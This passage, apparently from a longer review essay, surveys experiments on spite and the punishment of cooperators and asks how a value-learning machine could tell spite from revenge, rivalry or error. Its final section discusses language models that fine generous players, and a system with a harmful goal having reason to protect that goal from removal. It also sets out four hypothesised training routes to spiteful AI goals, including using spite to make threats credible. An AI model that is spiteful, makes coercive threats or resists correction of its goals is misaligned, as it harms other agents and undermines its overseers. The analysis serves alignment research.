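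The same explanation could apply to a study of pastoralists by Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann. People burned more money where resources were scarce than where they were abundant. This evidence comes from outside the usual student samples and suggests that hardship can make people more willing to harm each other. However, Watson and colleagues point out that scarcity also brings competition, so it is unclear whether hardship or competition explains the result. A herder's habit of wishing others ill may be partly self-interested if their losses leave more for his own animals.

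### Does the experiment create the malice?

People in a laboratory experiment may press a button that destroys a stranger's money because they have nothing else to do. This is most plausible when pressing it is free, since someone with a spite weight of exactly zero can then press it out of curiosity and lose nothing. Abbink and Sadrieh tried to prevent this by placing the choice within a much longer task of rating advertisements. Karakostas and colleagues accept that a desire to do something may inflate the results of the simplest games, but they cite an experiment by Sadrieh and Schröder that tried to control for it and still found destruction. They also point out that boredom cannot explain differences between versions of a game. A bored person had as much reason to press the button in Abbink and Sadrieh's open version as in the hidden one.

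The laboratory setting does not seem to explain the harm. Karakostas and colleagues found that in money-burning and joy-of-destruction games, people destroyed money more often in field and online experiments than in laboratories, after allowing for other features of the design. Published studies reported somewhat less destruction than unpublished ones, so journals do not appear to favour nasty results. But experiments outside the laboratory also give people the option to destroy money, so these comparisons do not answer the main objection.

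Watson and colleagues ran a better test, in which participants could use a slider to help a partner as easily as harm him. The partner was a computer program, but participants did not know this. Of 346 participants, 66.5% added points to the partner's score, 25.1% left it alone and 8.4% took points away. Based on earlier experiments, Watson and colleagues had predicted that 10% to 40% would take points away. Many of those experiments let participants only do harm or do nothing, and Watson and colleagues suspect that this inflated the rates. They did not run a version without the option to help, so the comparison is only suggestive. Their use of the word "partner" may also have encouraged generosity.

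They ran the game mainly to find out whether people copy spite. Before choosing, participants read invented information about earlier players. Some read that most of these players, or the highest scorer, had taken points from a partner. Others read that those players had added points or done nothing. On a scale from −10 (paying ten points to do the most harm) to +10 (paying ten to do the most good), people who read about spite chose about 1.25 lower than people who read about generosity. It made no difference whether the example came from the majority or the top scorer. Even after reading about spite, most people were generous.

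Some of the 8.4%, or 29 people, may also have lowered the score by mistake. When Watson and colleagues asked participants what they had done, only 9 of the 29 correctly said that they had lowered the score, and 13 did not answer. The rate falls to 2.6% if only those 9 meant to do it, or to 6.4% if the 13 who did not answer also meant to.

### How many people are malicious?

An experiment to estimate costly, unconditional malice should make participants pay to harm others, offer them something else to do, and leave them with no grievance, no fear and no richer partner to envy. No experiment described here meets all these conditions, but the closest ones produced similar estimates. Watson and colleagues' estimate is between 2.6% and 8.4%, depending on how many people were confused. Bauer et al., in *Nastiness in Groups*, studied destruction that cost the person doing it money, in samples totalling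 more than 10,000 participants. According to Jeon and Mago, about 4% of people destroyed money when they decided alone and 13% when they decided in a group, where no one person was clearly responsible. With the one-sided games included, the estimates range from 0% to 15.5%, and around 5% seems the most reasonable guess.

Milder ill will is more common. Corgnet, Espín and Hernán-González (2015), in *The cognitive basis of social behavior*, asked 150 American students to choose between pairs of payments to themselves and a stranger. When the choice was between $2 each and $2 for themselves with $1 for the stranger, 14% chose to leave the stranger with less. This is close to the 11.5% in Chowdhury and colleagues' study, where harm was also free. In another choice, 31% took $2 each over $3 for themselves and $5 for the stranger. They gave up $1 to deprive the stranger of $3, the same ratio as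 in Watson and colleagues' game, where far fewer people did harm. The rate was probably higher here because the stranger would have come out ahead, and many of the 31% may simply have wanted equal shares.

The 5% could be too high or too low. If "unconditional" means willing to harm anybody, it is too high, because one attack on one stranger cannot show that, and the sums were so small that few of these people gave up anything they would miss. But the figure also leaves out people with a positive spite weight below 1/3, who would not attack at a ratio of 1 to 3. Students and online workers may also differ from everyone else.

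### Sadism

None of these games measures sadism, because the person who destroys the money never sees the victim's face and losing a few pounds is hardly suffering. Evidence of sadism has to come from what people report about themselves and from cruelty outside the laboratory.

Buhler (2025), in *Understanding Sadism*, reviews both kinds. He defines sadism more broadly, as wanting more suffering for its own sake, with or without pleasure, and includes the wish to see people suffer because they deserve it. He writes that in various surveys a substantial number of people agree with statements such as "I have hurt people for my own enjoyment" and "I enjoy seeing people hurt". He gives no percentages, and respondents may exaggerate or hide the truth.

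Some of the standard questions also measure things other than pleasure in cruelty. Buhler rejects "Watching a fist-fight excites me", because a person can enjoy the spectacle without wanting anyone to be in pain, and "I have humiliated others to keep them in line", because the aim may be control. The same objection applies to a question he accepts, about sometimes being so angry that one wants to hurt people, because plenty of angry people would agree with it without enjoying cruelty.

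Harmful behavior is more convincing evidence of sadism when the harm brings no other benefit. Buhler's examples include murderers who invent elaborate tortures for strangers, and children who torment a brother or sister at home, where there is no audience to impress. Others are people who spoil online games just to annoy the other players, and internet trolls who send flashing images to people with epilepsy in the hope of causing a seizure. The trolls' behavior is hard to explain unless they want somebody to suffer. These cases show that sadism exists, but they are no guide to how common it is, because people notice and record them for being shocking.

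## Why do people punish cooperators?

No single motive explains all antisocial punishment. Revenge and rivalry both have good experimental support, and distraction or tiredness may make such punishment more common. A student who gives 5 tokens and pays to fine another who gave 20 might also resent him for making the others look stingy, or might feel that nobody should stand out. Because all these motives can lead to the same fine, experimenters try to tell them apart by changing what players know about each other, what a fine costs, or how often the players meet.

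### Revenge for earlier fines

In most of the sixteen cities, students who had received more fines in the previous round spent more on fining people who gave at least as much as they did. Herrmann and colleagues suggested that free-riders who are fined may blame the generous members of their group and take revenge by fining them in the next round.

A player who wants revenge for a fine can't be sure whom to blame, because players in the standard game never learn who fined them, as Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013) point out in *Homo homini lupus*. If one of the other three members of his group imposed the fine and he picks a target at random, he has a one-in-three chance of fining the right person. People can still want revenge and take it out on the wrong person. This inaccuracy also helps to explain why so much revenge would count as antisocial. Any fine that the lowest contributor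 in a group imposes in return is antisocial by definition, whoever fined him.

Sylwester and colleagues review better evidence, from experiments in which players could see who had fined them and retaliate. In one by Denant-Boemont and colleagues, contributions fell under these conditions, but held steady when players could fine others a second time without knowing who had fined them. In a similar experiment by Nikiforakis, players could retaliate only against people who had just fined them. Cooperation dropped sharply, and so did the punishment of free-riders, presumably because punishers feared retaliation. Players who had been fined despite contributing more than the punisher were more likely to retaliate than players who had been fined for giving too little. Another study found that people mostly retaliated when they felt angry and did not feel guilty.

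But revenge doesn't explain every case. A few students in the sixteen cities punished cooperators in the first round, before anybody had fined them. The stealing game in *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* had only one round, so punishers had no earlier fine to avenge. The paper also reanalyses an older experiment with the same design, in which 16% of Indian participants and 3% of Americans punished partners who had not stolen from them.

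### The wish to come out ahead

Raihani and Bshary argue in *Punishment* that much punishment is competitive. Typically, a punisher spends 1 token to take 3 from the target, and so gains 2 tokens relative to the target even if the target never changes his behaviour. This would explain why people still punish in the last round of a game, and why they sometimes punish targets who will never find out.

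Researchers have used stealing games to test whether people punish because they were harmed or because they ended up with less than the other player. Raihani and McAuliffe let one player steal 20 cents from another, and varied the starting amounts so that the thief ended up poorer than the victim, equally well off or richer. Victims punished thieves more than honest partners only when the thief ended up richer. A later stealing game, with 2,400 participants, gave a more mixed result. American victims punished 27% of thieves who ended up richer than them and 11% of those who did not. Indian victims punished 50% and 19%. Americans hardly ever punished honest partners, so the loss alone must have provoked some American victims, but victims in both countries punished more often when the thief ended up richer.

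These victims may only have wanted equality. Houser and Xiao tested this with a game in which one player divided money and the other could pay $1 to reduce the divider's share by any amount. About two-thirds of those who punished took away more than they needed to make the shares equal. They seem to have wanted more than equality, although they might also have been angry about a stingy offer.

Anger is less likely to explain the results of Saijo and Nakamura's game, which had no fines. They raised the return on a contributed token from 0.7 to 1.43 tokens for every member, so that each player would earn most by contributing everything. Many still held tokens back. A player who kept a token lost 0.43 but deprived each of the others of 1.43, and so gained 1 token relative to each of them. Saijo and Nakamura concluded that some people care more about their rank than about their earnings. Others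 may not have noticed that contributing was now in their own interest.

In *Punishment as a Means of Competition* (Paál and Bereczkei, 2015), 80 players could see how much money everyone had accumulated, and the final prizes depended on rank, with much the largest going to the winner. How much a player contributed had no significant effect on the fines he imposed or received. In the last two rounds, players who had fallen behind fined others more. They did not seem to be taking revenge, because the fines a player imposed did not depend significantly on those he had received in the round before. However, richer players received significantly more fines in only one of the five rounds with punishment, which is odd if people were fining strategically. The experiment shows that people will use fines to compete when there is a prize for winning, but not that they want to be ahead for its own sake,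 since anyone who cared only about money had the same reason to compete.

Changing the price of a fine is a stricter test of whether people punish to get ahead of others. If a fine costs the punisher as much as it costs the target, the gap between them stays the same, so a person who only wants to get ahead should not fine anyone. In a Swiss experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, free-riders behaved this way. They often fined cooperators when each unit they spent took about 3.3 from the target, but never when it took only 1. Cooperators fined free-riders at either price, so they were probably not doing it to get ahead.

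Raihani and Bshary cite Egas and Riedl's study as evidence that antisocial punishment is extremely rare when a fine costs the punisher as much as the target, but the figures that Sylwester and colleagues report from it do not support this. Antisocial punishment made up 28% of all punishment at the usual price, about 20% at equal prices, and 13% when the punisher had to pay three times as much as the target lost. People generally buy fewer fines when fines cost more, so the number of antisocial fines may have fallen faster than these shares suggest. But rivalry cannot explain the antisocial fines that people still bought at equal or higher prices. In the opening section's formula for envy, the spite weight is e/(1 + e), which stays below 1 however large e becomes, and a fine at equal prices is worthwhile only if the weight is above 1. These punishers either hated the target more than rivalry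 alone could explain, cared about something other than money, or made a mistake.

Rivalry, like envy, does not easily explain the most typical case of antisocial punishment, because the target is already poorer than the punisher, at least in that round. The punisher may want a bigger lead, but he has less reason to worry about the top contributor than about members whose earnings are closer to his own. A fine puts him 2 tokens further ahead of the target but sets him back 1 token against each of the other two members, so on average he gains nothing on the group. Rivalry could still explain the fine if he has singled out one person as his rival.

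People may also see strangers as members of an opposing group. Goette and colleagues tested this with members of Swiss army platoons. When the groups had to compete, people directed most of their fines at members of the other group, including its cooperators. Belonging to different groups did not make people fine cooperators more without that competition. This is good evidence that competition can cause antisocial punishment, but the standard game has no opposing group, so it is hard to say how often players imagine one.

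### Resentment of generosity

Groups of four are too small to show whether punishers single out the most generous person. *Justine Effect* (Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues, 2014) therefore used groups of twelve. Its 118 players changed groups after every round so that they could not hold a grudge against a particular person. The title refers to Justine, the heroine of a novel by the Marquis de Sade, who suffers for her virtue.

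Players who gave more generally received fewer penalty marks, but within the top quarter of contributors, those who gave more received more. The highest contributors in a round received an average of 0.31 marks, compared with 0.16 for other players above the median. Thirty contributions far above the rest drew an average of 0.47 marks. The average across all players was about 1.64, so being very generous was still much safer than being selfish. The small increase at the very top is compatible with Andrews's finding that punishment did not rise with contributions in any of the sixteen cities, because it would be hard to see in groups of four.

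The most obvious explanation is that generous people make others look bad. In an American experiment by Parks and Stone, participants voted to expel both the most selfish members of their group and members who gave a lot to the common pool and used little of it. Parks and Stone suggested that people disliked the comparison and did not want to live up to such a high standard. Philippsen and colleagues found that defectors fined cooperators slightly more when most others cooperated, which also fits this explanation.

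People may also punish cooperators to enforce a norm against standing out. The Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa, for example, mock anyone who acts like a "big shot". In some societies where gifts create obligations, a few people reject offers of more than half the money in a game where rejection leaves both players with nothing. Someone who rejects 70 out of 100 gives up 70 and deprives the other player of 30, but he may do this to avoid being in the other player's debt rather than out of spite.

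If people punish generous contributors because they feel ashamed beside them, the punishers should be people who gave little, whereas a norm against standing out should also lead people who gave an ordinary amount to punish. In Kuběna and colleagues' experiment, most of those who fined the top contributors were free-riders or low contributors, which fits embarrassment better. But the harshest punishers also fined low contributors, often in the same round, so they cannot have been punishing only generosity.

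Other evidence also counts against the idea that people punish cooperators to enforce a norm against generosity. If people wanted cooperators to stop showing off, they could tell them so. But when Masclet and colleagues let players express disapproval without taking money from the target, players reprimanded free-riders and not cooperators, although they did fine cooperators when they could. This suggests that people who fine cooperators mainly want them to lose money and care little about correcting their behaviour. Philippsen and colleagues also found no sign that people punish others for being unusual. A norm against generosity may well exist in particular societies, but it doesn't explain antisocial punishment well in general.

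### Distraction and tiredness

People may have hostile impulses that they usually restrain, and punish cooperators when they are too distracted or tired to restrain them. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, students tried to remember either a three-digit or an eight-digit number while they played ten rounds in pairs. In an average of 2.6 rounds, students with the longer number punished a partner who had given at least as much as they had, compared with 1.0 rounds for students with the shorter number. They punished free-riders in 1.9 rounds, compared with 1.5 for the other group, but this difference was not statistically significant. Partners changed every round, so students had no way, except by chance, to take revenge on the person who had just fined them.

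Two details weaken this result. Students with the longer number also contributed less, so some of the increase may come from free-riders fining others who gave the same amount. Zhao and colleagues also report that students who were supposed to remember eight digits but recalled three or fewer punished less than the others, as expected if the mental load was responsible. But their percentages imply that only about seven students in the whole experiment recalled so few, and some of those played a version without fines.

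In *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity and changes*, Ordali, Marcos-Prieto and colleagues (2024) tired one group of participants with about 45 minutes of self-control tasks, such as suppressing their emotions. A comparison group did similar tasks that needed no self-control. Everyone then played several games once each, with anonymous partners. In the larger of two experiments, with 403 participants, the tired group was less likely to punish free-riders and more likely to choose what Ordali and colleagues call spiteful punishment, but total punishment did not change significantly. The smaller experiment, with 44 participants, found no significant difference in punishment.

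Ordali and colleagues use "spiteful" in an unusual sense, to mean punishing another player at random. They count the punishment of cooperators separately and do not report a significant increase in it. Tired participants punished about as often as the comparison group but chose their targets less carefully, perhaps because working out who deserved a fine took too much effort. If tiredness had released a hidden wish to hurt people, we would expect more punishment overall. But carelessness about targets does not explain why tired participants in both experiments also behaved more aggressively in a game about seizing a resource. In the smaller experiment, 86% of the comparison group chose the peaceful option, compared with 41% of the tired group.

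The theory behind the experiment, that self-control runs out with use, is controversial, and a large replication attempt across many laboratories failed. Ordali and colleagues think most earlier experiments were too short, with tasks of about ten minutes. They found more sleep-like activity at the front of the brain in the tired group, but acknowledge that they have not shown it caused the change in behaviour. They also cannot rule out general mental fatigue as an explanation, although the two groups did not differ in how tired they said they felt.

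Even if both results hold up, poor self-control is not a motive. It can explain why a person acts on an angry or envious impulse that he would otherwise have resisted, but not why he has the impulse. It can also lead him to punish a cooperator by mistake, when he had no wish to harm one.

### What evolution favoured and what people want

Biologists use "spite" for an act that reduces the lifetime reproductive success of both the actor and the target. Under W. D. Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours a social act if rb > c, where c is the cost to the actor, b is the benefit to the other individual, and r measures how closely the two are related compared with the average in the population. A harmful act has a negative b, so it can meet this condition only if r is also negative, meaning that the victim is less closely related to the actor than the average competitor is. The actor's relatives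 can then benefit from having a weaker rival.

Raihani and Bshary point out that harming a rival is more useful when competition is local. Suppose an animal loses c by inflicting a loss of h on one of its n rivals. The rivals' average falls by h/n, so the animal gains relative to that average only if h is more than n times c. With three rivals, the victim must lose more than three times as much as the attacker, and with a hundred rivals, more than a hundred times as much. In a large population, the attacker bears the whole loss c while all the other competitors share the benefit. If a few neighbours compete for scarce food, harming one of them can benefit the attacker.

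Spite may have helped fairness to evolve. Patrick Forber and Rory Smead's *The evolution of fairness through spite* (2014) models a game in which one player offers to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. When players are more likely to meet others who behave differently from themselves, spite can evolve, and fair play becomes more likely to evolve. Fair offers are a good defence against players who would rather have nothing than accept a low offer. The model shows only that human fairness could have begun this way.

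None of these theories explains what a person wants when he fines somebody, which is what a value learner has to learn. Evolution may have favoured anger because angry individuals kept their rank, but an angry person may only want the other person to suffer. Similarly, people like sugar because it helped their ancestors survive, but somebody who eats a cake is not usually trying to survive. Evidence that spite was once useful therefore does not show that people who punish cooperators today are competing for status.

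### Why the motive matters

Revenge is the best established of these motives, because people retaliate more when they know whom to retaliate against. The wish to get ahead also has strong support in two-player games and under competition, but it explains less well why people fine generous people who are already behind. Embarrassment is plausible, though most of the evidence for it is indirect. Poor self-control may increase antisocial punishment without being a motive for it.

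A machine acting for these people could often give them what they want without hurting anyone. Revenge usually depends on a belief about who did what, so the machine should check the facts before it helps a player take revenge. A player who fines the wrong person would probably regret it if he learned the truth. If he has the right person, an apology or compensation might satisfy him. Someone who wants to get ahead of a rival by 2 tokens would do better to earn 2 more than to spend 1 on a fine, although a machine that served both rivals could not put each ahead of the other. If generosity embarrasses people, hiding who gave what would remove the comparison. If a person is exhausted, the machine may only need to ask him again after he has rested.

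These remedies will not work for everyone. Some people will reject compensation because they want the other person to suffer, and some may have no grievance, rivalry or embarrassment to resolve. They want the harm itself, so a machine can satisfy them only by causing it.

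## Can a value learner tell spite from revenge, deterrence or error?

A value learner can often tell spite from revenge, deterrence or error, provided it sees people choose under different conditions and its designers have already assumed something about how people make mistakes. More observation cannot replace that assumption, which also largely determines whether the learner treats spite itself as a mistake.

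### Ill will or carelessness

A value learner needs a rule that connects what a person wants to what he does. People do not always pick the option they prefer, so the rule has to allow for slips. The most common one in AI research, according to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is Boltzmann rationality, in which the chance of an act rises with its utility. For a player who either fines someone or does not, it gives

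P(fine) = 1 / (1 + e^(−bΔu))

Here Δu is the utility of fining minus the utility of not fining, and b measures how reliably the player picks the better option. If b is zero, he picks either option with equal probability, and as b becomes very large, he almost always picks the better one.

Suppose a player buys one deduction point against a cooperator 20% of the time, at a cost of 1 token to himself and 3 to the target. His utility from doing so is Δu = −1 + 3σ, where σ is his spite, and he does it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−bΔu)), where b is how reliably he acts on his preferences. Any pair of values for which b(1 − 3σ) = ln 4 gives a probability of 20%. He could be selfish and careless (σ = 0, b about 1.39), mildly spiteful and reliable (σ about 0.24, b = 5), or slightly kind and even more careless (σ about −0.13, b = 1). Watching more rounds at this price would not help a machine tell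 these possibilities apart.

If each point destroys 6 tokens instead of 3, the selfish player, who doesn't care about the extra harm, still fines 20% of the time, but the spiteful one fines about 90% of the time. If the machine initially assigned equal probability to these two explanations, a single fine at the new rate would make spite 4.5 times as likely as carelessness. Three in a row would make it about 90 times as likely.

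Another test is to let the player pay 1 token to give the target 3. The careless player would also do this 20% of the time, because it is the same kind of slip. The spiteful player would do it about once in 5,500 chances. This is a good reason to prefer a slider that can raise or lower the target's payoff, like the one Watson and colleagues used, to a button that can only lower it.

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, apply the same idea to ordinary choices about payoffs. Participants chose between two allocations, each with a payoff for themselves and one for another player, and every payoff was drawn at random between 1 and 5. When there is a fixed total to divide, giving the other player more also changes the gap between the two, so generosity looks the same as a dislike of inequality. Random payoffs let the other player's payoff and the gap vary separately.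 Most participants put some positive weight on a stranger's payoff but weighted their own about nine times as heavily, which corresponds very roughly to a σ of −0.11. Antisocial preferences were more common than previously estimated.

But these are preferences over payoffs only. Participants met the same partners repeatedly and could take turns choosing, so some may have picked a stingy allocation to retaliate for an earlier one. A model with no term for history would classify that retaliation as ill will.

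### Varying one condition at a time

Changing the price can show that a player values the harm, but not why. Other changes can help identify his reason. The table shows what should happen to his fines on cooperators if he has only one reason for them.

| Reason for the fine | Each point does twice the harm | Nobody has fined him before | The target will never know | The fine cannot change who is ahead |
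|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spite | More fines | No change | No change | No change |
| Revenge | More fines | Fines stop | Little change | No change |
| Deterrence | More fines | No change | Fines stop | No change |
| Rank | More fines | No change | No change | Fines stop |
| Random error | No change | No change | No change | No change |

Real people mix these motives, so a learner should expect fines to become rarer but not stop. To allow for revenge, it can let the spite weight depend on the past, for example σ = s + rF, where F is the number of points the target has previously assigned to the player. If s is 0 and r is 0.1, the player has no reason to fine anyone until that person has assigned him four points, which raises his spite weight towards them to 0.4, above the threshold of 1/3. The learner can estimate s from rounds in which F is zero, and then r from later rounds.

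*The cost of noise* (2021), which studies games with a random element in punishment, reports that, as expected, players spent more on fining both cooperators and free-riders after receiving more fines in the previous round. The link held after controlling for what the punisher and the target had contributed. But a player who constantly fines others will provoke fines in return, so his record would show the same link even if he had no wish for revenge. A safer test would let a random draw decide which fines take effect, then compare the players who were fined with those who were spared.

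Limiting a game to one round does not rule out deterrence, because a punisher who cannot gain from the target's later contributions may still hope that the target will behave better outside the laboratory. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, therefore hid some of the punishment from its target. In their game, a player entrusted 5 Swiss francs to a trustee, the experimenters multiplied the money, and the trustee returned 0%, 25% or 50% of it. The player could then pay to reduce the trustee's earnings by two francs for every franc he spent. In the open version, the trustee learned of the punishment. In the hidden version, he was not told and could not work it out from his final payment. In a third version, a computer decided how much to return, so the trustee had done nothing wrong.

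The 111 punishers, all men, punished trustees more for returning nothing than for being fair, even when the punishment was hidden from the trustee. They punished less when a computer had made the trustee's decision. So some of them wanted wrongdoers to lose money even if nobody learned a lesson from it. They spent more on punishment when the trustee would find out, which suggests deterrence, although they may also have wanted him to feel bad.

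A few players punished trustees who had returned half, the fairest option available. They spent no more on this when the trustee would find out about the fine, and Crockett and colleagues suggest that they wanted to do damage rather than send a message. That is plausible, but there were few such cases, and careless fines would show the same pattern. As the table indicates, an experiment can distinguish plain spite from random error only by varying the harm a fine does, and this one kept the ratio of cost to harm fixed.

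### Rank, loss and price

*Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2005) found that when a fine cost the punisher as much as the target, free-riders stopped fining cooperators, while cooperators spent even more on fining free-riders. The free-riders may have stopped because they only wanted to get ahead, which an equal-cost fine can't achieve, or because harm had become more than three times as expensive. A player with a fixed spite weight of 0.5 and no interest in rank would fine at the original price and stop when the costs were equal.

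A better test would keep the price the same and vary how many tokens the players start with. Suppose a player has 30 tokens, and a point still costs 1 and destroys 3 of a rival's. If the rival has 31 tokens, one point puts the player ahead, 29 to 28. If the rival has 50, the player is still far behind. A player who buys a point against the first rival but not the second probably cares who is ahead.

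If a rival cares instead about the size of the gap between his money and the other person's, no choice over money will separate rivalry from spite. Like envy, a concern for the gap is equivalent to a fixed spite weight, so a rival and a spiteful person can make the same choices at every price. They differ only in whether they want the other person's loss for its own sake or as a measure of their own success.

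The equal-price test does show how strong resentment of free-riders can be. In *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (Weber, Weisel and Gächter, 2018), 272 participants contributed to a shared pot. A random draw then decided whether each person's fines would destroy 3 units or 1 for every unit spent. Because the draw came after the contributions, the two groups differed only in this price. People who had shown earlier that they cooperate when others do spent an average of 1.19 units on fining lower contributors when each unit destroyed 3, and 0.56 when it destroyed 1. People who had shown that they never cooperate voluntarily spent 1.19 and 0.68. About half of the spending therefore remained at the equal price, where a fine could not narrow the gap and, errors aside, was worthwhile only to someone with a spite weight above 1.

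Experiments on theft have produced conflicting answers about whether victims mind the loss itself or having less than the thief. Raihani and McAuliffe's *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity* supports the second explanation. Marczyk's *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality* (2017) argues that earlier studies confounded inequality with other factors. When Marczyk created inequality without inflicting a loss on anyone, participants did not reliably punish it. Inequality seemed to matter mainly when it accompanied a loss. A learner that had seen only thefts that left the thief richer than the victim could not tell these two explanations apart.

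### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

All these tests rely on prior beliefs, including beliefs about what counts as wrong. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, gave 358 people stories about invented societies in which an authority caught somebody doing something unfamiliar, such as "daxing". If participants had read that the act was harmful, they thought an authority who punished it cared about justice. If they had read that it was harmless, they took the same punishment as a sign of bias against the offender. Likewise, a machine whose prior beliefs treat generosity as harmless will infer spite from a fine on the top contributor. If those beliefs allow that the community might disapprove of standing out, the machine may infer an attempt at justice.

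Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behavioural data can make such assumptions unnecessary. They divide a person into a reward function, which is what he wants, and a planner, which turns his wants into actions and contains all his biases and mistakes. The machine observes only the actions. For any pattern of behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. To prove this, they take a planner that produces the observed behaviour no matter what the person wants. The result holds even if the machine knows what he would do in every possible situation, and therefore the result of every test in the table.

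The reliable, spiteful player's utility is his own payoff minus 0.24 times the target's, and his b is 5. Reversing the signs of his utility and b gives a man who wants to be poor and wishes the target well, but whose b is −5, so he reliably chooses what he likes less. The two reversals cancel out, so, like the spiteful player, he fines 20% of the time when a point destroys 3 tokens and 90% when it destroys 6.

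Nobody would believe this explanation, but preferring simpler explanations does not rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and reversing two signs adds almost nothing to that length. Some absurd explanations are among the shortest, such as that the player wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. A sensible explanation has to describe people's actual biases, which are complicated. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann do not prove that the sensible explanation is always longer, and the comparison depends on the programming language. But their argument about reversed signs is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to determine whether someone wants something or its opposite.

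People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The worked example relied on several such assumptions, including that b is positive, that b is the same at both prices, and that mistakes do not depend on how much harm they do. Without the last of these, a third explanation fits. The player may be indifferent to the target but, whenever he chooses, mistakenly treat each token the target loses as worth 0.24 to himself. He would then fine exactly as often as the spiteful player at every price, so no one could tell from his behaviour whether the 0.24 reflects a want or a mistake.

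Even access to a person's thoughts or brain activity may not reveal their motive. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker. She may want Bob's money and have calculated that she holds the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. If we could read the procedure in her head, we might know which, but only if we already knew what each part of it represented. Brain scans of people who punish are similarly ambiguous. Crockett and colleagues note that punishment activates regions linked to reward, but these regions also respond to the prospect of distant benefits, so the activity could reflect pleasure in revenge or hope of deterrence.

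Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more useful assumption, resource rationality, which attributes many mistakes to limited time and mental effort. A learner built on it gives more weight to choices people have thought about for longer. Suppose that, in the worked example, more time to think doubles b. When a point destroys 3 tokens, the careless player and the spiteful player both drop from 20% to about 6%. When it destroys 6, the careless player again drops to about 6%, while the spiteful player rises from 90% to about 99%. The experiments on mental load and tiredness are a rough version of this test, but they did not vary the harm done by each point. This approach still assumes that considered choices come closer to what a person wants, though most people would probably accept that.

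### Is spite a preference or a mistake?

Some apparent spite comes from false beliefs. Macé and colleagues mention that negotiators often overestimate how much one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a divorcing husband refuses a clause that would give his wife £10,000 and cost him nothing, because he thinks the money must come out of his share. A machine that doesn't know what he believes will mistake his refusal for spite. If he signs after someone explains the clause, he had refused because of his false belief and not out of spite.

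The harder case is a person who has the facts right and pays to hurt someone anyway. The data fit equally well whether he wants to do harm or anger has distorted his choice. Designers who say that nobody really wants this have therefore put their own view of what is worth wanting into the description of his mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The designers could explain away generosity in the same way. Someone who anonymously gives a stranger money also ends up poorer, and they could describe him as a selfish man who overrates other people's gains. If they call spite an error and generosity a preference, they need a reason other than liking generosity more.

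A reasonable reply is that people often regret what they did in anger. If a player says the next day that he wishes he had not fined anyone, he himself is judging that he made a mistake. This fits the suggestion by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that a person's preferences are better understood as how he would act if he were more thoughtful, reflective and informed. Relying on regret also treats spite and kindness alike, because a person may equally regret giving a gift or letting an enemy off.

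But regret is imperfect evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own values change with trivial things such as the order of the questions, and that some people change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. A machine that chose when and how to ask could therefore influence the answer. People may also say what sounds respectable. When Crockett and colleagues asked punishers about their motives, they rated retribution 1.75 on average on a five-point scale and deterrence 3.06. Their ratings of retribution were almost uncorrelated (0.02) with how much they spent on it.

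A more convincing test would let the player cancel the fine a day later and take his token back. He would then face the original choice again when calm, with money at stake instead of only his reputation. If he cancels, the machine has good grounds for treating the fine as a lapse, at least if his calmer judgement should count for more. If he knows the facts and leaves the fine in place, designers can't cite regret as a reason to call it a mistake, and they would need a moral argument for disregarding what he wants.

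## Do AI systems pick up spite from people?

There is little evidence so far that AI systems pick up spite from people. Language models are programs trained to predict text and usually adjusted afterwards with human ratings. Some have fined generous players or given up points to lower a rival's score. But these results vary a lot with the model and the wording, and some look quite unlike human behaviour.

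A model that fines a cooperator may be copying what a person would do. The fine may also have an unrelated cause, such as a quirk in how the model handles numbers. Or the model may have a lasting goal of harming others, which it would pursue in situations unlike its training. Developers can often change copied behaviour by changing the instructions or examples, but a lasting goal would be harder to remove because a system that has one generally has a reason to protect it.

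### Four routes from training to spite

Macé and colleagues describe four ways training could produce a spiteful goal. They make arguments about what training might reward and do not claim that any existing system has become spiteful.

Training might favour spite because a system scores higher when other agents give in to it, and they give in more often if it seems willing to accept heavy losses to hurt them. Spite then serves as a commitment that makes the system's threats believable. This is most likely in games like Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, because the best reply to an opponent who won't swerve is to swerve.

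Training can also reward harm if developers keep whichever agent scores highest. Suppose an agent has 10 points, its rival has 11, and the agent can give up 1 point to make the rival lose 3. The agent then wins 9 to 8. The move helps the agent even if the rival never learns to fear it. If the developers instead judged each agent only by its own points, the same move would count against it.

A third possibility is imitation. A system trained to copy someone who often retaliates may acquire the goal of hurting wrongdoers because that goal predicts their choices well. This can happen even if the person isn't spiteful, because a false belief like the divorcing husband's can lead to similar choices.

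Finally, a system may learn a useful habit and apply it too widely. Suppose a group of agents learns to cooperate until somebody defects and then to punish the defector forever. Once they all do this, nobody defects, so the punishment never happens and training never corrects it for being too harsh. After training, one accidental defection could set off the punishment. Macé and colleagues think something similar may have happened in people. Revenge probably evolved because it deterred attacks, but a review they cite found that people sometimes take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence.

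Of the ways an AI system could become spiteful, only imitation clearly involves picking up spite from people. Agents that had never seen any human data could still become spiteful by competing with one another, so even a perfect filter on human examples would not rule out spite.

### Playing a part

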